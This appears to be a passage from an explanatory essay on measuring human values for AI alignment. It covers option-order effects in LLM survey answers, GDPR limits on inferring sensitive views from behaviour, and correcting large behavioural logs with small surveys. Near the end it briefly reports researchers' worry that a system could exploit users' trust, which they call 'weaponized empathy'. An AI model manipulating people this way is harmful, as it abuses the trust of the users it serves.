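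When developers ask people questions, they can at least look for non-attitudes by repeating some questions and offering "don't know" as an answer. They can't check behavioural traces this way, because a woman with no opinion on a jet-fuel tax still books flights, and her bookings look like anyone else's.

### Tests that depend on the order of the options

A language model's answers to survey questions can depend on how the questions are formatted. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions to five leading models and changed only the order of the options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. In another test, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries above lives in others when it had to choose, but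 it picked "no preference" every time when that option was added.

Later work has found the same weakness. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the opinions in a model's training data and measured how its agreement with them changed. Listing the options in reverse order usually reversed the direction of the change. Libovický (2026) adds, in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, that a model can match people's average answers without matching how the answers relate to each other. For example, it might correctly estimate how many people are religious and how many oppose divorce, but miss that they tend to be the same people. He recommends letting the model reason before it answers, sampling dozens of answers and using several measures.

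*ALPHA*'s typical gain in representativeness was about 0.015 on a comparable scale. The gain may still be real, because the researchers presumably tested the models in the same format before and after training, but it would be much more convincing if it also appeared with the options in a different order. The same is true of gains from annotation. Agarwal and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using open-ended dilemmas, though they then rely on a language model to score the answers.

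### Reasons, approval and consent

Researchers can ask someone in a survey why she avoids beef, or whether she is glad to have spent an hour watching videos. Her shopping and viewing records contain neither answer. They also don't show that she agreed to let anyone draw conclusions from them. An annotator knows she is supplying data, but someone who clicks on a headline has not, just by clicking, agreed to let a company infer her political views.

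Inferring people's values from their behaviour raises a legal problem in the European Union, because Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs and certain other sensitive matters, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to information someone could infer. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law on declarations of interests. The authorities published these declarations online, including information about a person's spouse or partner. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation even if the form never asks about it. According to the law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, anyone who processes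 data that could indirectly reveal such things needs a legal basis under Article 9 as well as the usual one under Article 6.

A log of the political headlines an identifiable user clicks on would probably count. Totals for large groups are not personal data if nobody can identify a person from them, but someone has to process the individual records to produce the totals.

The European Commission has proposed loosening these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. The exception would cover "incidental or residual" processing, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. A developer who collects clicks in order to infer political opinions would probably not qualify, because the processing is deliberate.

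Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the package's two halves had "diverged sharply" by June 2026. The half amending the EU's AI Act had reached a provisional agreement in May, while the GDPR half lagged behind. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* explains that the AI half would permit some use of sensitive data to detect bias. This might help a developer check whether a chatbot serves religious users badly, but it would not give the developer general permission to train the chatbot on beliefs inferred from those users' clicks.

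Reusing surveys raises a milder form of the same concern. People who spoke to an interviewer in 2018 agreed to answer questions about their values, but few could have expected a language model to write advice based on their answers.

### Correcting a large log with a small survey

A developer with permission to use both sources could use behavioural traces to cover many people and a survey to measure the error in predictions made from those traces. Suppose a hypothetical country has 6 million adults, 5 million of whom use a platform, and a model predicts from users' clicks whether they support a jet-fuel tax. Researchers then interview 1,200 adults chosen at random. Of these, 1,000 are users, and they agree to let the researchers look up the model's predictions about them.

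| Step | Support for the tax |
|---|---|
| Model's prediction for all 5 million users | 62% |
| Model's prediction for the 1,000 users interviewed | 60% |
| What those 1,000 users said | 53% |
| Corrected estimate for all users: 62 + (53 − 60) | 55% |
| What the 200 non-users said | 40% |
| Estimate for all adults: (5 × 55 + 1 × 40) ÷ 6 | 52.5% |

The interviews show that the model overestimates support among users by 7 points, and they also reach people who leave no traces. By chance, 60% of the interviewed users were predicted supporters, compared with 62% of users on the whole platform, and the traces are used to correct the estimate for this difference. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

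The benefit of the traces depends on the correlation $r$ between the model's predictions and people's answers. With millions of traces and the best possible adjustment, $n$ interviews give an estimate as precise as about $n/(1-r^2)$ interviews without traces. At a correlation of 0.6, roughly the correlation for predicting party from Facebook Likes, 1,000 interviews are equivalent to about 1,560. At 0.3, closer to the results for personality, they are equivalent to only 1,100. For a national average, it may be simpler to interview another hundred people.

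Traces are more useful for small groups. A survey estimate based on ten interviewees in a town has a margin of error of about 30 points, but the town may have 5,000 users. The developer could take the model's prediction for those users and subtract the national error of 7 points. This assumes that the model is wrong by the same amount everywhere, which is most likely to be false for a minority whose clicks mean something different. If the model underestimates support in that group by 5 points, subtracting 7 leaves the estimate 12 points too low. The survey should therefore include enough people from each such group to measure the error separately, even if this leaves fewer interviews for the majority.

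### Asking where the guesses are weakest

Researchers have tested similar mixtures with a language model's guesses in place of traces. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, had a small model predict which of two replies each person would prefer, then replaced 20% of the predictions with the true preferences. To choose which ones, they compared the small model's predictions with those of three stronger models and looked for likely errors. The value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ is roughly proportional to

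$$s_{ij} \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho-1}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the expected error of the prediction, $w_i$ is any priority the developer gives that person, and $U_i$ measures how accurately the labels already represent her, from 0 to 1. In the main experiment $\rho$ was −5. A question for someone with a $U_i$ of 0.7 then counts 2.5 times as much as an equally uncertain question for someone at 0.9, which directs the questions towards people the model represents badly.

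Models trained on the mixed labels recovered 75–86% of the difference between training entirely on guesses and training entirely on true preferences. Using the true preferences to correct the remaining guesses, as in the survey example, mainly helped the people whose preferences the model predicted worst. But the experiment used synthetic people and preferences, and real people are less consistent. Starting guesses based on clicks may also be worse than those from a language model that has read a description of the person.

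Mahbub and colleagues tried something similar for the three countries that their method predicted worst. They divided each country's questions into four sets. In each set, they fixed the least certain answer to the survey's real one, then ran the search again. The table shows how accurate the model then was on new questions, compared with fixing answers to randomly chosen questions:

| Country | Least certain questions | Random questions |
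|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% | 42% |
| Britain | 76% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% |

It is surprising that so few answers could make such a difference, and the exact figures may not hold up because they come from a single random seed. One possible explanation is that the inferred answers for Nigeria were consistent with each other but largely wrong, and fixing one of them pushed the search towards a different pattern.

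A platform could choose its questions in the same way, asking a customer why she has stopped buying beef only when her purchases fit more than one explanation.

### Letting people check what was inferred

Another option is to show people what was inferred about them. Yun and colleagues had 20 people chat with a chatbot for a month, then used a language model to predict their answers to a standard values questionnaire. The predictions agreed moderately well with participants' own answers, but overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants objected when the system gave too much weight to a passing remark, missed cultural nuances or stereotyped them.

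Even so, 13 of the 20 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues worry that a system could exploit this trust, a danger they call "weaponized empathy". Such trust also makes people's approval of an inference weaker evidence that it is right.

A developer could reduce this problem by having people answer a few questions about their values first, and only then showing them what the system inferred and the messages or clicks behind it. If their answers differ from the inferences, people can say which is right and why. They can also refuse to let the developer use any of this information.
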